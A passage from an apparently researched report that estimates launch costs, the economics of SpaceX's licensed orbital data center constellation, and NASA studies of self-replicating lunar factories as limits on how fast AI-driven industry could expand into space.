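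Free labor would not change the rocket equation either. With a 150-ton payload, cargo makes up about 3 percent of Starship's lift-off mass. Better engineering can improve this somewhat, and SpaceX is aiming for 200 tons in later versions, which would cut every figure in the table by a quarter. Carrying ten times as much cargo with the same propellant would require a different kind of engine.

So a robot economy might reduce the cost from $51 per kilogram to between $5 and $10, or a little lower with very cheap energy. At $10, launching a million tons would cost $10 billion, less than the $12.7 billion in AI capital spending that SpaceX reports for 2025, so money would hardly limit the first shipments of machinery to other worlds. Launching the race ending's trillion tons from Earth would still cost $6 quadrillion at $6 per kilogram, about 50 times the world's yearly economic output.

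### Something worth launching

Cheap transport creates an industry only if people have something worth sending. Heiss and Morgenstern warned NASA that it should build a Shuttle only if it could show what the Shuttle was for. They expected most of the savings to come from bringing satellites back for repair and reuse, which the Shuttle rarely did. Jones and colleagues make a similar point by comparing Starship to the Airbus A380, a giant airliner meant for routes between large hubs. Travel shifted instead toward direct flights on smaller planes. A half-empty Starship could cost more per kilogram than a full Falcon 9.

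Falcon 9's record partly supports this objection. In 2025, after a decade of booster landings, customers other than SpaceX bought only 42 of its 165 flights, by longyield's count. But this is a weak test of demand, because SpaceX kept the price near $74 million instead of selling to outside customers at cost. Starlink, which did get launches at cost, grew to $11.4 billion in revenue in 2025, nearly three times that of the space division.

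In the scenarios, AI-run industry is its own customer, as SpaceX is with Starlink. It builds rockets to get the power, computing or raw materials that space offers, so it doesn't need outside buyers. This answers the objection about missing customers, but it doesn't explain why the AI would put a machine in space instead of using it on Earth.

Automation could even make building on Earth more attractive relative to building in space. An ordinary car costs about $20 per kilogram. On Forethought's figures, launching something that simple would cost about $50 per kilogram, or two and a half times as much as making it. If robots made everything except propellant 90 percent cheaper, the car would cost $2 per kilogram and the launch $10, or five times as much. An AI trying to grow quickly would then build on the ground while there was room, unless machines in space were several times as productive.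 The race ending of *AI 2027* fits this reasoning fairly well, because its robots spread through the solar system only after they have filled the special economic zones and large parts of the ocean.

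## SpaceX's million-satellite plan and the case for computing in orbit

In the right orbit, a solar panel faces the Sun almost all the time, and Forethought estimates that it produces three to five times as much energy as the same panel at a good site on Earth. SpaceX wants to use that energy in orbital data centers, which are satellites that run AI chips on solar power and send the results down. This is why it aims to launch a million tons a year. If the plan works, SpaceX will have built a mass-launch industry for ordinary commercial reasons, perhaps before anyone has a robot economy.

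### The application and the license

On January 30, 2026, SpaceX asked the Federal Communications Commission, the US agency that licenses satellites' use of radio, for permission to operate up to one million data center satellites. It called the system a "first step towards becoming a Kardashev II-level civilization" (quoted in the public notice, FCC 2026). The term, from the Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev, means a civilization that can use all the energy of its star. A million satellites of 250 kilowatts each would collect 250 gigawatts, which is less than a quadrillionth of the Sun's output and about 50 doublings short of all of it (own arithmetic here and in the rest of this section).

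SpaceX asked to operate the satellites at altitudes between 500 and 2,000 kilometers, in shells up to 50 kilometers thick. The satellites would send data by laser to the Starlink network, which would relay it to the ground, according to IEEE ComSoc's *SpaceX FCC filing to launch up to 1M LEO satellites*. The application letter gave no details of the satellites, according to Broadband Breakfast's *SpaceX Seeks FCC Approval For One Million Satellites in Space* (2026). Elon Musk presented the first detailed design in June, days before SpaceX's stock-market listing.

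The FCC received more than 1,500 public comments, according to Bloomberg's *SpaceX Receives Government Approval to Launch Space Data Centers* (2026). Amazon's satellite business, its competitor Viasat and the American Astronomical Society asked the agency to reject the plan. Amazon called it a "lofty ambition rather than a real plan", according to the Los Angeles Times' *SpaceX gets approval for 1 million data center satellites* (2026). Peter Plavchan, a physicist at George Mason University, argued that a company could fill every useful altitude with cheap satellites and so keep everyone else out.

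The FCC approved the plan, with limits, on November 25, 2026. According to TechRadar's *FCC clears SpaceX's 1-million-satellite Starmind constellation*, it licensed the radio links that the satellites will use for backup, tracking and control at altitudes up to 1,002 kilometers. It accepted SpaceX's debris-avoidance plan only for altitudes below 600 kilometers, and SpaceX must file another before going higher. The approval doesn't cover Starship launches, which the FAA licenses.

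SpaceX must have one satellite working by November 25, 2033, then 100,000 by 2035, 500,000 by 2038 and the full million by 2040. If it misses a deadline, it loses the authorization, according to International Business Times UK's *Donald Trump's FCC Clears Elon Musk's Million-Satellite Plan Despite Concerns Over Collisions* (2026). The first deadline is generous, since SpaceX hopes to start in 2028, but the last is tight. If SpaceX leaves the second half million to the final two years, it will have to deploy a satellite about every two minutes, as well as replace those that wear out.

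### Musk's forecast and SpaceX's warning

At Davos in January 2026, Musk said that "the lowest cost place to put AI will be space" within two years, or three at the latest (Pashankar and Grush, 2026, *SpaceX seeks FCC nod to build data center constellation in space*). That means by January 2028, or January 2029 at the latest. He also predicted that orbit would hold more AI capacity than Earth within five years (The Next Web, *SpaceX’s IPO filing says its orbital data centres may never work*).

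In April, Reuters reported a more cautious passage from SpaceX's draft prospectus, which warned investors that the company's plans for orbital computing "involve significant technical complexity and unproven technologies, and may not achieve commercial viability". The Star's *Exclusive-SpaceX says unproven AI space data centers may not be commercially viable* (2026) explains that US law requires such warnings and that they also protect companies from lawsuits. The warning is therefore weak evidence that SpaceX expects to fail.

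SpaceX's schedule is better evidence against Musk's date. The first satellites are due in 2028 at the earliest, so for his date to hold, orbit would have to become the cheapest place for AI almost as soon as they arrived.

### Chips already in orbit

AI chips work in space. The American startup Starcloud launched a 60-kilogram satellite with an Nvidia H100, a standard data center chip, in November 2025. The next month it ran Google's Gemma language model on the satellite and became the first company to train a language model in orbit, The Next Web reports. China's Three-Body Computing Constellation has 12 working satellites and has run Alibaba's Qwen3 model.

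Google announced its research project Suncatcher in November 2025, and the first prototype launched on a Falcon 9 on October 1, 2026. Google built the satellite with the imaging company Planet to test how four of Google's AI chips cope with launch, radiation and extreme temperatures (Rojas, 2026, *Google tests AI chips in orbit with Project Suncatcher satellite*). Its solar panels supply about one kilowatt, and Google has confirmed that it is working, according to The Free Press Journal's *AI Data Centres In Space?*. Google and Planet plan to launch two more satellites in 2027 to test laser links. Google thinks orbital computing could become affordable around 2035, six or seven years after Musk's date, if launch costs fall to about $200 per kilogram.

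Going from one kilowatt to one gigawatt takes 20 doublings, and these tests provide little evidence about cost, though they are more useful on radiation. Before the launch, Google put its chips in a proton beam and found no permanent faults up to about 20 times the dose they would receive in five years at 550 kilometers. The memory began behaving irregularly at 2.7 times the five-year dose.

But the radiation dose rises steeply with altitude. Forethought expects chips at 800 to 1,000 kilometers to degrade within a year or two, even with shielding, so the upper part of SpaceX's licensed range is a poor place for them. Keeping the satellites below 600 kilometers would also satisfy the FCC's debris condition, but a million of them would then have to fit in a band 100 kilometers deep.

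### What constant sunlight is worth

Forethought compares the cost of supplying one kilowatt without interruption for five years. On the ground, solar panels with 12 hours of batteries and a gas turbine for bad weather cost $5,590. In orbit, panels like Starlink's cost $1,198 and weigh 17.56 kilograms. That weight includes spare panels, because cheap silicon cells lose about 8 percent of their output each year in space. Orbital power is therefore cheaper if launch costs less than:

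(5,590 − 1,198) / 17.56 ≈ $250 per kilogram

Musk has said solar power is ten times cheaper in space than on the ground because it needs no batteries there. That is about right if the ground site has no gas backup and launch costs $50 per kilogram. The ground site would cost $20,307 per kilowatt, including $14,000 for batteries, while orbital solar would cost about $2,080. But Forethought thinks builders should normally have backup power, and orbit would be less than three times cheaper than a ground site with a gas turbine.

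Power is also a fairly small part of a data center's cost. The next table gives Forethought's totals for one gigawatt over five years. The last column leaves out the $25.6 billion of computing hardware, which costs the same in every case.

| Case | Total | Without computing hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Ground, connected to the grid | $37.6B | $12.0B |
| Ground, off-grid, solar and batteries | $42.5B | $16.9B |
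| Ground, off-grid, solar with gas backup | $36.8B | $11.2B |
| Orbit, launch at $250/kg | $48.2B | $22.6B |
| Orbit, launch at $100/kg, 17 percent less mass | $35.0B | $9.4B |
| Orbit, launch at $50/kg, 54 percent less mass | $30.3B | $4.7B |

Computing in orbit becomes about as cheap as computing on the ground when launch costs fall to around $100 per kilogram, which Forethought expects when each Starship stage flies about ten times. At that launch price, orbit is 5 percent cheaper than the cheapest ground case, and at $50 it is 18 percent cheaper. A company might well move its data centers to save 18 percent, but that is far from making them several times as productive, because most of the money goes on chips, which don't get cheaper in orbit.

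Chip failures also add to the cost of computing in orbit. On the ground, a technician can replace a dead chip and keep using the power supply and cooling around it, but nobody can do that in orbit. Forethought assumes that 9 percent of the computing capacity fails each year, which leaves 0.91⁵, or about 62 percent, after five years. To make up for the lost 38 percent, it adds 38 percent to the cost of launch and of all hardware except the chips. In the $100 case, this adds about $2.6 billion, which is more than orbit's $1.8 billion advantage over the cheapest ground case.

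The 9 percent comes from a Meta cluster of 16,384 chips on the ground, which had 419 hardware failures in 54 days. If every failure had destroyed a chip, the rate would be 17 percent a year, and computing in orbit at $100 per kilogram would only just match computing on the ground. The 38 percent surcharge is probably too high, though, because capacity falls gradually and averages about 80 percent over the five years, so a 25 percent surplus would deliver the same total computing. Orbit has no dust or humidity but more radiation, and nobody has run enough chips there to know the failure rate.

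### How large the radiators must be

Many critics regard cooling as the fatal problem. Data centers on Earth give their heat to air or water. A satellite has neither and can only radiate it away as infrared light. The Stefan-Boltzmann law gives the power radiated by each square meter of surface:

P = ε × σ × T⁴

Here ε is the emissivity, which is 1 for a perfect radiator, σ is a constant (5.67 × 10⁻⁸ watts per square meter per kelvin to the fourth power), and T is the temperature in kelvins. A perfect panel at 20°C, or 293.15 kelvins, that radiates from both sides gives off:

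2 × 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ × 293.15⁴ ≈ 838 watts per square meter

One megawatt therefore needs about 1,200 square meters, the figure The Next Web gives. Musk has said that a radiator only has to face away from the Sun, because space is at three kelvins. Cold surroundings help because they send almost no heat back, but the panel radiates faster only if it is hotter. The heat it radiates rises with the fourth power of its absolute temperature, so a modest increase in temperature makes a large difference.

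| Radiator temperature | Area per megawatt, ideal | Area per megawatt with Forethought's assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| 20°C | 1,194 m² | 1,580 m² |
| 40°C | 917 m² | 1,155 m² |
| 80°C | 567 m² | 673 m² |
| 150°C | 275 m² | 312 m² |

The areas in the last column allow for imperfect paint and for heat from the Sun and the Earth. They are slightly too low because Forethought's formula treats only 9 percent of the Earth's infrared as absorbed, while paint that emits infrared well also absorbs it well. Correcting this raises the area at 20°C by about 8 percent.

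Ordinary chips can't use the hottest rows of the table. They slow down at about 85°C, and the coolant has to be roughly 20 degrees cooler than the chip, so 60°C is about the limit without a heat pump.

A radiator's weight matters more than its area. Radiators like those on the International Space Station shed about 13 watts per kilogram, or 77 tons per megawatt. Forethought expects carbon fiber panels to shed 175 watts per kilogram at 20°C and 360 at 40°C, or 5.7 and 2.8 tons per megawatt. Nvidia's NVL72 server rack weighs about 1.36 tons and draws about 120 kilowatts, so a megawatt of servers weighs about 11 tons. The Next Web objects that radiators are no use if they weigh more than the servers they cool. Radiators of the space station's design would weigh about seven times as much as the servers, but carbon fiber ones would weigh only a quarter to a half as much.

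No one has flown carbon fiber radiators on the scale of a data center. NASA's ground tests of similar panels suggest about 90 watts per kilogram, which would make the radiators about as heavy as the servers. Forethought concludes that cooling is unlikely to be a major bottleneck. But it calculates that 1990s radiator designs would add $3.5 billion per gigawatt with launch at $100 per kilogram. The orbital data center would then cost $38.5 billion, more than in two of the three ground cases. So at $100 per kilogram, matching the cost of ground data centers depends on the better radiators, while at $50 orbit would be cheaper even with the old ones.

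New Atlas' *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation* describes a satellite with 110 square meters of two-sided radiators, which it turns edge-on to the Sun, and solar panels that produce up to 250 kilowatts. By the same formula, the radiators would shed about 135 kilowatts at 60°C. To shed all 250, they would have to run at about 115°C, which is too hot for the chips.

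This may not be a mistake, because some of the satellites will fly in orbits tilted 30 degrees to the equator. They will spend about a third of the time there in the Earth's shadow, so their panels have to produce extra power to charge batteries. Panels also weaken with age, so new ones need spare capacity. But in that case, the computing power of a million satellites may be closer to 135 gigawatts than to 250. Hugh Lewis, the astronautics professor, also told Scientific American that more elaborate cooling systems have more ways to fail.

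### A slow and a fast build-out

Forethought describes two cases to bracket how quickly orbital computing could grow, and warns that it has few good precedents for either.

| | Slow case | Fast case |
|---|---|---|
| Starship becomes rapidly reusable | Mid-2030 | By 2027 |
| Factories | Three, after one more in about 4.5 years | Four, after two more by the end of 2027 |
| Assumed output per factory | 1 to 10 Starships every two months | 1 to 20 Starships a month |
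| Starships built | 18 by 2031 | At least 48 by early 2028 |
| Time between flights | 6 days | 1 day |
| Launches | 1,095 in 2031 | More than 10,000 in 2028 |
| Computing in orbit | About 4 gigawatts launched in 2031 | Up to 100 gigawatts by the end of 2030 |

Forecasters expect companies to build perhaps 100 gigawatts of data centers on the ground by 2030. In the slow case, orbital data centers would add 4 percent to that. In the fast case, they would roughly equal it, so even then Musk's prediction of more AI capacity in orbit than on Earth would at best barely come true.

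The slow case also requires rapid reuse. To make 1,095 flights in a year, 18 Starships would have to fly 61 times each. As of October 2026, no Falcon 9 booster had flown more than 36 times in total. If each Starship lasted the ten flights assumed in the $100 price, the 18 would make only 180 flights and launch about two thirds of a gigawatt.

Starship made four flights between May and November 2026. To reach 1,095 in 2031, its yearly launches would have to double about every seven months, compared with 22 months for Falcon 9. This is conceivable because a young rocket can grow quickly from such a small base, but it would be an excellent result. In the fast case, launches would have to double every two months. Starship completed the first step of that case when it began deploying Starlinks in September 2026. The next step is rapid reuse by 2027, but no Ship has flown twice yet.

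### Kilowatts per ton

How many launches a gigawatt takes depends on specific power, the power a satellite delivers per ton of its mass. SpaceX's prospectus has a million tons a year carrying 100 gigawatts, or 100 kilowatts per ton. The slow case is much less favorable. If each of its 1,095 flights carries 150 tons:

4,000,000 kW / (1,095 × 150 tons) ≈ 24 kilowatts per ton

The table gives the number of flights needed to launch 100 gigawatts.

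| Payload per flight | At 100 kW per ton | At 24 kW per ton |
|---|---|---|
| 100 tons | 10,000 | 41,000 |
| 150 tons | 6,700 | 27,400 |
| 200 tons | 5,000 | 20,500 |

At the lower figure, adding 100 gigawatts a year would take four million tons, four times the million-ton target. SpaceX would have to launch a Starship carrying 150 tons every 19 minutes all year. According to Forethought, the FAA's site approvals currently allow at most 145 Starship launches a year. Those launches could carry about half a gigawatt at the lower figure and about two gigawatts at the higher one.

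The lower figure has better support for now. At 100 kilowatts per ton, a satellite can weigh only 10 kilograms per kilowatt. Panels like Starlink's weigh 17.6 kilograms per kilowatt of continuous power. Forethought's lightest panels and radiators together weigh about 11.2, which exceeds the limit even without chips.

SpaceX may be counting peak power from new panels. In that case, the panels and radiators would take about 8 kilograms per kilowatt, leaving 2 for the chips, frame, thrusters and everything else. Nvidia's rack alone weighs 11 kilograms per kilowatt. Much of that is a steel cabinet that a satellite doesn't need, but Forethought's most optimistic case removes only about half the rack's mass.

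If SpaceX did reach 100 kilowatts per ton, Starship launches wouldn't need to be nearly as cheap. A satellite that weighs a quarter as much costs the same to launch at $400 per kilogram as the heavier one does at $100. Cheap computing in orbit could then begin with reusable boosters and expendable Ships, years before anyone solves the heat shield problem.

### Linking the satellites

Inference, the work of answering users' requests, is already fairly easy to do on satellites. It splits into independent pieces that separate satellites can handle, and the trip to the ground and back adds only a few milliseconds.

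Training a large model is harder. Thousands of chips each work on part of the data, and after every step they have to combine their corrections to the model before continuing. Suppose a model has a trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and each correction takes two bytes. With a common method, every satellite would send about four trillion bytes per step. Today's laser links between satellites carry at most about 100 gigabits per second over thousands of kilometers, so communication alone would take more than five minutes per step. A ground cluster usually finishes the whole step in well under a minute.

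Google's long-term design for Suncatcher addresses this by flying 81 satellites within one kilometer of their common center, where a pair of transceivers might carry one or two terabits per second. The exchange would then take 16 seconds at best. But the satellites would have to hold formation very precisely. At 250 kilowatts each, they would also have only about 20 megawatts in total, while the largest training clusters on the ground approach a gigawatt.

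Starcloud proposes instead to dock modules of about 40 megawatts to one large station, which would avoid the laser links, but no one has assembled anything like this in orbit either. To fit a module into a 150-ton flight, Starcloud would need to pack about 270 kilowatts into each ton, even if the solar panels flew separately. Nvidia's rack has about 90 kilowatts per ton.

Training methods that combine corrections less often would ease the problem, as would a market that needs far more inference than training. Until then, orbital data centers will probably run models trained on the ground.

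### Chips may run out before rockets do

Forethought thinks chip production may be a tighter limit than launch by the time Starship can fly thousands of times a year. At $25.6 billion per gigawatt, the computing hardware for 100 gigawatts a year would cost about $2.6 trillion. The tech industry spent roughly $580 billion on data centers in 2025, according to The Next Web. Launching the same 100 gigawatts at $100 per kilogram would cost about $410 billion, even at the lower specific power.

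A shortage of chips would also make orbit much less useful for AI progress. SpaceX could install the chips it launches on the ground instead, so moving them to orbit adds computing only if they would otherwise sit unused for lack of electricity. Musk seems to expect a chip shortage, since his Terafab project with Intel includes processors for orbital data centers.

### Before and after 2030

Forethought doubts that orbit will hold a meaningful share of computing before 2030, and little that happened in 2026 suggests otherwise. SpaceX has a license and a rocket that reaches orbit, but cheap launch depends on flying each Ship many times. Forethought thinks orbit could host much or even most new computing capacity in the 2030s. That seems possible but optimistic, because even its slow scenario assumes much faster progress than Falcon 9 has achieved.

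Both estimates assume no transformative AI, meaning AI that speeds up the whole economy. The scenario endings assume it arrives, so the estimates don't apply to them directly. A robot economy would build satellites and rockets faster, but also power plants and batteries. If it cut launch costs from $100 to $10 per kilogram and every other cost by 90 percent, the $100 case and the three ground cases would all cost a tenth as much, and orbit's cost advantage would still be only 5 percent.

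A special economic zone would also remove one of the best current reasons to put data centers in orbit, which is the difficulty of building them on the ground. In many parts of the US, a new data center can wait up to five years for a grid connection, and in the 2026 midterms, voters approved dozens of proposals to restrict data centers, according to CBS News' *SpaceX gets FCC approval for 1 million satellites to build data centers*. In a zone, the AI could put solar panels in the desert right away.

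Forethought estimates that 100 gigawatts of solar-powered data centers on the ground would take up 5,000 to 10,000 square kilometers. The Sahara alone covers about 9 million square kilometers, enough for at least 90 terawatts, which is roughly ten doublings from 100 gigawatts. If capacity doubled every year, an AI would have about a decade before a lack of land forced it to put data centers in space.

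## Self-expanding factories on the Moon: the NASA study of 1980 and the bootstrapping model of 2013

An AI that ran out of room on Earth would need to build industry elsewhere. How soon it could do so depends on how much equipment it lands there and how fast that equipment multiplies. Engineers estimated both for the Moon in 1980 and again in 2013.

### A hundred-ton seed

In the summer of 1980, NASA and the American Society for Engineering Education ran a ten-week study of space automation at the University of Santa Clara in California. *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982) includes one team's design for a factory that would land on the Moon, dig up soil and build a copy of itself.

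The team decided in advance that the factory, or "seed", would weigh 100 tons, very roughly what four Apollo missions could have landed, and would copy itself in one year. The engineers then estimated how much machinery the factory would need to make 100 tons of its own components in a year.

| Part of the seed | Job | Estimated mass (tons) |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical processing | Separates soil into useful elements | 15.3 to 76.4 |
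| Solar canopy | Covers the factory with solar cells | 22 |
| Fabrication | Casts and machines parts, makes electronics | 0.1 to 20.4 |
| Paving robots | Melt soil into a floor of basalt slabs | 12 |
| Assembly | Puts parts together, stores and repairs them | 6.1 to 7.2 |
| Mining robots | Dig, haul and level soil | 4.4 |
| Central computer | Runs the factory | 2.2 |
| Radio beacons | Guide the robots | 1 |

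The total is between 63 and 146 tons. Since 100 tons lies inside that range, the team considered the design tentatively feasible, though it called the figures crude estimates. A 63-ton factory that makes 100 tons a year copies itself in under eight months, while a 146-ton factory needs nearly a year and a half (this report's arithmetic, here and in the rest of this section, unless a source is named). Chemical processing accounts for most of the difference between the two masses.

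In the team's growth table, each working year takes two calendar years, presumably because the Moon's two-week nights stop solar-powered machines. The seed spends its first working year unpacking and paving. After that, each factory can build its own copy, which doubles their number every working year, or all of them can work together on one copy at a time. Working together is faster because each new factory starts helping sooner, much as savings grow faster when the bank adds interest every day instead of once a year. At best, this multiplies the number of factories by about 2.7 each working year.

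| Calendar years since landing | Tons per year, each factory copying itself | Tons per year, factories working together |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,600 | 8,300 |
| 20 | 51,200 | 1.2 million |
| 30 | 1.6 million | 184 million |
| 40 | 52 million | 27 billion |

According to the study's text, output could grow to about a million tons a year in ten years. This means ten working years, or 20 calendar years, and is possible only with the faster method. At that rate, output would reach a trillion tons a year about 47 years after the landing, if the Moon were big enough. That output would take ten billion factories, but about three billion would cover the Moon's whole surface. In the five years that the race ending allows, one seed factory would become about six.

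*Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* reports a faster estimate from workshops that the Space Studies Institute held between 1978 and 1980. The workshops considered lunar factories of 15 to 107 tons that doubled every 90 days. At that rate, a million tons of equipment would become a trillion within the five years of the race ending. But these factories could copy only some of their own parts, and the rest would still have to come from Earth.

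### Finding the elements in lunar soil

Closure is the share of a factory's own parts, by mass, that it can make from local material. To estimate it, the NASA team first asked whether lunar soil contains the right elements. For each element, they calculated how many kilograms of soil the factory must process per kilogram of finished machinery:

R = O / (E × I)

Here O is the element's share of the machinery, I is its share of the soil, and E is the fraction of it the chemical plant recovers, which the team set at 93 percent.

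Soil from the Moon's dark plains is 13.2 percent iron. If iron makes up 20 percent of a machine, the factory needs 0.20 / (0.93 × 0.132), or about 1.6 kilograms of soil for each kilogram of machine. Copper makes up only 14.4 millionths of the soil. If the same machine is half a percent copper, the factory has to dig up about 373 kilograms of soil per kilogram of machine to get the copper, so one rare element can determine how much the whole factory has to mine.

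The team tried three recipes for the factory's composition.

| Recipe | Elements | Soil per kilogram of output, for full closure |
|---|---|---|
| Materials used by American industry | 84 | 2,984 kg |
| Average non-fuel resources used by people | 28 | 1,631 kg |
| The lunar factory's own design | 18 | 45 kg |

All three recipes pass 90 percent closure with only 2 to 14 kilograms of soil. Reaching the last 10 percent takes between several times and a thousand times as much digging. The lunar design does best because it avoids rare elements. For example, it uses aluminum wire wrapped in spun basalt where a factory on Earth would use copper and plastic.

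A factory that has all the elements still has to turn them into parts. An appendix to the study, *LMF Parts Fabrication Sector*, estimates that the seed would contain about a million parts. To prove that the factory could make all of them, engineers would have to list every screw and spring, which would probably take tens of thousands of hours. The team instead argued that four processes (plaster casting, metal vapor deposition, extrusion and laser machining) could make the common types of parts. One casting robot would make molds for 100 parts every 52 minutes, all year. The team's argument is reasonable for pipes and brackets, but it doesn't cover electronics. The appendix gives a mass of 7 tons for the equipment to make electronics, while the study's main table gives 3 tons.

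### Why chips and bearings are the hardest parts

Earlier studies of space manufacturing had found that 90 to 96 percent closure was possible for particular products. Freitas and Gilbreath call the remainder "vitamin parts" and list microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments as examples. These parts weigh little but take a lot of equipment to make. The balls in a good bearing have to be round to within a fraction of a micrometer, and the machines that grind them also run on precision bearings. Hard bearing steel also needs carbon, which makes up about 0.01 percent of lunar soil.

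Every machine that fills a gap has parts of its own, and some of those may be new gaps. Suppose each missing part requires, on average, r further kinds of parts that the factory can't yet make. The total number of new parts per original gap is then:

1 + r + r² + r³ + … = 1 / (1 − r)

If r is 0.5, filling one gap means learning to make two parts. At 0.9 it means ten, and at 0.99 a hundred. If r is 1 or more, the list never ends. The Earth's economy makes all its own machines, so a complete set exists, but the team admitted that nobody knew how small such an economy could be.

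Chips are the extreme case because they need very pure silicon, many specialized chemicals and lithography machines, which print circuit patterns onto the silicon. A single lithography machine for the most advanced AI chips weighs more than 150 tons, 1.5 times as much as the entire seed. Simpler chips need lighter equipment and would be good enough to control a bulldozer.

### How imports grow

Take a 100-ton factory with 95 percent closure. Every ton it adds contains 50 kilograms from Earth. After ten doublings:

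100 × 2¹⁰ = 102,400 tons

(102,400 − 100) × 0.05 = 5,115 tons of imports

The imports weigh 51 times as much as the original seed. About half of them arrive during the tenth doubling. That half weighs 2,560 tons, more than SpaceX put into low orbit in 2025. Landing one ton on the Moon takes about six tons in low orbit, so if the factory doubles every year, delivering the tenth year's imports would take about 154 Starship flights carrying 100 tons each to low orbit.

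| Closure | Imports per ton added | Imports during the 10th doubling | Imports during the 20th doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 percent | 100 kg | 5,120 tons | 5.2 million tons |
| 95 percent | 50 kg | 2,560 tons | 2.6 million tons |
| 99 percent | 10 kg | 512 tons | 524,000 tons |
| 99.9 percent | 1 kg | 51 tons | 52,000 tons |

Even at 95 percent closure, an outpost could manage ten doublings but not twenty. If closure stays fixed, the outpost can keep doubling only while its deliveries double too. If SpaceX reached its target of a million tons a year and sent everything to the Moon, about 167,000 tons would land each year. At 95 percent closure, that would let the outpost add 3.3 million tons a year, a limit it would reach after about 16 doublings.

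Growing from a million tons to a trillion, as the race ending might require, is harder still. To do it with no more than another million tons from Earth, the outpost would have to make 99.9999 percent of its own mass, and in practice it would need its own chip industry.

### Six steps to full closure

In 2013, four NASA researchers published a much lighter plan, *Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization* (Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues, online 2016). It begins with 7.7 tons of equipment that can't copy itself. This equipment makes cruder machines, which make better ones, until the Moon has an industry as advanced as the Earth's. The researchers compare this to starting with the machines of the 1700s and catching up with the present in a few decades.

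The first set consists of five small excavators, two chemical plants, a metal refinery, a machine that makes solar cells, eight 3D printers, three humanoid robots and a power station. It draws 64 kilowatts and turns 20 kilograms of soil an hour into 4 kilograms of parts. Electronics make up about 5 percent of its mass, so a set like this would have 95 percent closure if everything else came from the Moon.

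| Generation | What it consists of or makes | Who controls it | Source of electronics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | Machines from Earth that make gases, water, crude alloys, ceramics and solar cells | People on Earth, or at a lunar base | Built into the machines |
| 2.0 | Crude, inefficient machines with greater total output | People on Earth | Finished boxes from Earth |
| 2.5 | Adds plastics, rubber and some chemicals | People on Earth | Boxes from Earth, a few simple local components |
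| 3.0 | Larger plants, more chemicals, simple fabrics | People on Earth, with trials of autonomy | 90 percent local, chips from Earth |
| 4.0 | Large plants, advanced materials, lithography machines | Robots under close supervision | 95 percent local |
| 5.0 | Factories for chips and robots, shipyards | Robots under loose supervision | 99 percent local |
| 6.0 | All necessary materials and machines | Robots, almost alone | 100 percent local |

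Second-generation machines weigh 2.5 times as much as the originals because the first lunar alloys are poor, and third-generation machines weigh 1.5 times as much. The third generation also makes 80 tons of construction equipment to build dust-free laboratories for electronics work. By the fifth generation, the industry is stockpiling material for six spacecraft, which will carry 72 tons of machines and robots to the asteroid belt.

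Metzger and colleagues calculate that if the printers run at half their maximum rate, 12 tons landed over about 20 years lead to 156 tons of industry with 60 humanoid robots. At full speed, they get 40,000 tons and up to 100,000 robots, but 41 tons have to land, because a faster-growing industry needs more imports before it can make its own electronics. With two years per generation, the six steps after the first landing take 12 years. Growing from 7.7 to 40,000 tons in that time means doubling every year, the same rate that *AI 2027* and Binder give for industry on Earth.

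The results are very sensitive to a few assumptions.

| Change to the model | Effect |
|---|---|
| Sunlight for 40 percent of the month, down from 70 | Growth falls by more than a factor of ten |
| Printers as slow as commercial ones of the time | Up to ten years per generation |
| Robots that assemble three times as fast | About 12 tons landed |
| Robots that assemble three times as slowly | About 83 tons landed, or six to eight more years |

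The 70 percent figure applies only to a few ridges near the poles, where the Sun rarely sets. These ridges are small, so an industry that grew a thousandfold would have to spread to places with ordinary lunar nights, and its growth would then slow.

Printing speed matters even more. The model assumes about half a kilogram an hour per printer, while commercial machines of the time managed 0.10 to 0.15. At ten years per generation, the six steps would take 60 years. Adding printers helps only up to a point, because the factory has to copy the printers too. A 300-kilogram printer that makes 0.1 kilograms an hour for 70 percent of the time needs:

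300 / (0.1 × 0.7) ≈ 4,290 hours

At that rate, a printer needs nearly six months to print its own weight (the paper gives three, apparently by mistake), and adding more printers doesn't shorten that time. Metzger and colleagues suggest printing molds instead and casting most parts in aluminum or iron, which should easily reach a kilogram an hour. The 1980 team had also chosen casting.

Metzger and colleagues assume that the industry triples every year after full closure, which means it doubles every 7.6 months. They don't derive this rate from their model. The industry would then use more energy than the United States after another 11 years, and a million times as much 12 years after that. At this rate, 40,000 tons of industry would grow to a trillion tons in 15 or 16 years, so a first landing in 2030 would lead to a trillion tons around 2060. *Space Development and Space Science Together,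 an Historic Opportunity* (2016) gives a more cautious estimate than the 20-year figure, with several decades needed to establish such an industry.

### Trials with lunar soil, power and landers

The Moon's soil is more than 40 percent oxygen by mass, bound in minerals. Engineers have practiced extracting this oxygen more than any other step. NASA teams and their partners tested oxygen plants on the Hawaiian volcano Mauna Kea in 2008 and 2010, and Metzger and colleagues wrote that NASA had by then field-tested only basic oxygen systems.

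Laboratory work has advanced since then. In 2020, researchers at the University of Glasgow reported removing 96 percent of the oxygen from simulated lunar soil by passing a current through it in molten salt, which left a powder of mixed metals. In 2023, a NASA team melted simulated soil with a laser in a vacuum chamber and detected carbon monoxide, from which oxygen can be recovered in a further step. The same year, the rocket company Blue Origin announced that it had made solar cells from simulated soil. In 2024, Chinese scientists reported producing water and iron by strongly heating real lunar soil from the Chang'e 5 mission.

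All these trials took place on Earth with small amounts of material. They support the chemistry of the first generation fairly well, but a plant on the Moon would also have to withstand abrasive dust and sharp temperature changes for years, and the metal powder would still have to be made into a motor or a printer.

Power generation is further behind. The nuclear generators that Apollo astronauts left on the Moon produced about 70 watts each. In 2018, American engineers in the Nevada desert ran a small reactor, designed to produce about one kilowatt of electricity, for 28 hours. NASA decided in 2025 to have a 100-kilowatt reactor ready for launch by about 2030. One such reactor could supply the 64 kilowatts needed by the first set of equipment in the 2013 model, but the seed factory in the 1980 study would need 17.

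Robots can land on the Moon, though not yet reliably. China landed four probes between 2013 and 2024, and India landed one in 2023. The American company Firefly landed its Blue Ghost upright in March 2025 with about 100 kilograms of instruments, which worked until nightfall two weeks later. Landers from the American company Intuitive Machines tipped over in 2024 and 2025, and landers from Japan's ispace crashed in 2023 and 2025. Delivering Metzger's first set would take about 77 landings with Blue Ghost's payload. A working lunar Starship could deliver it in one landing, after refueling in orbit.

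### Throwing cargo off the Moon

A mass driver can launch a lunar factory's exports without propellant. The usual design is a long row of magnetic coils that switch on one after another. Each coil pulls a carrier forward and switches off as the carrier passes. At the end of the track, the carrier releases its load, brakes and returns for the next one.

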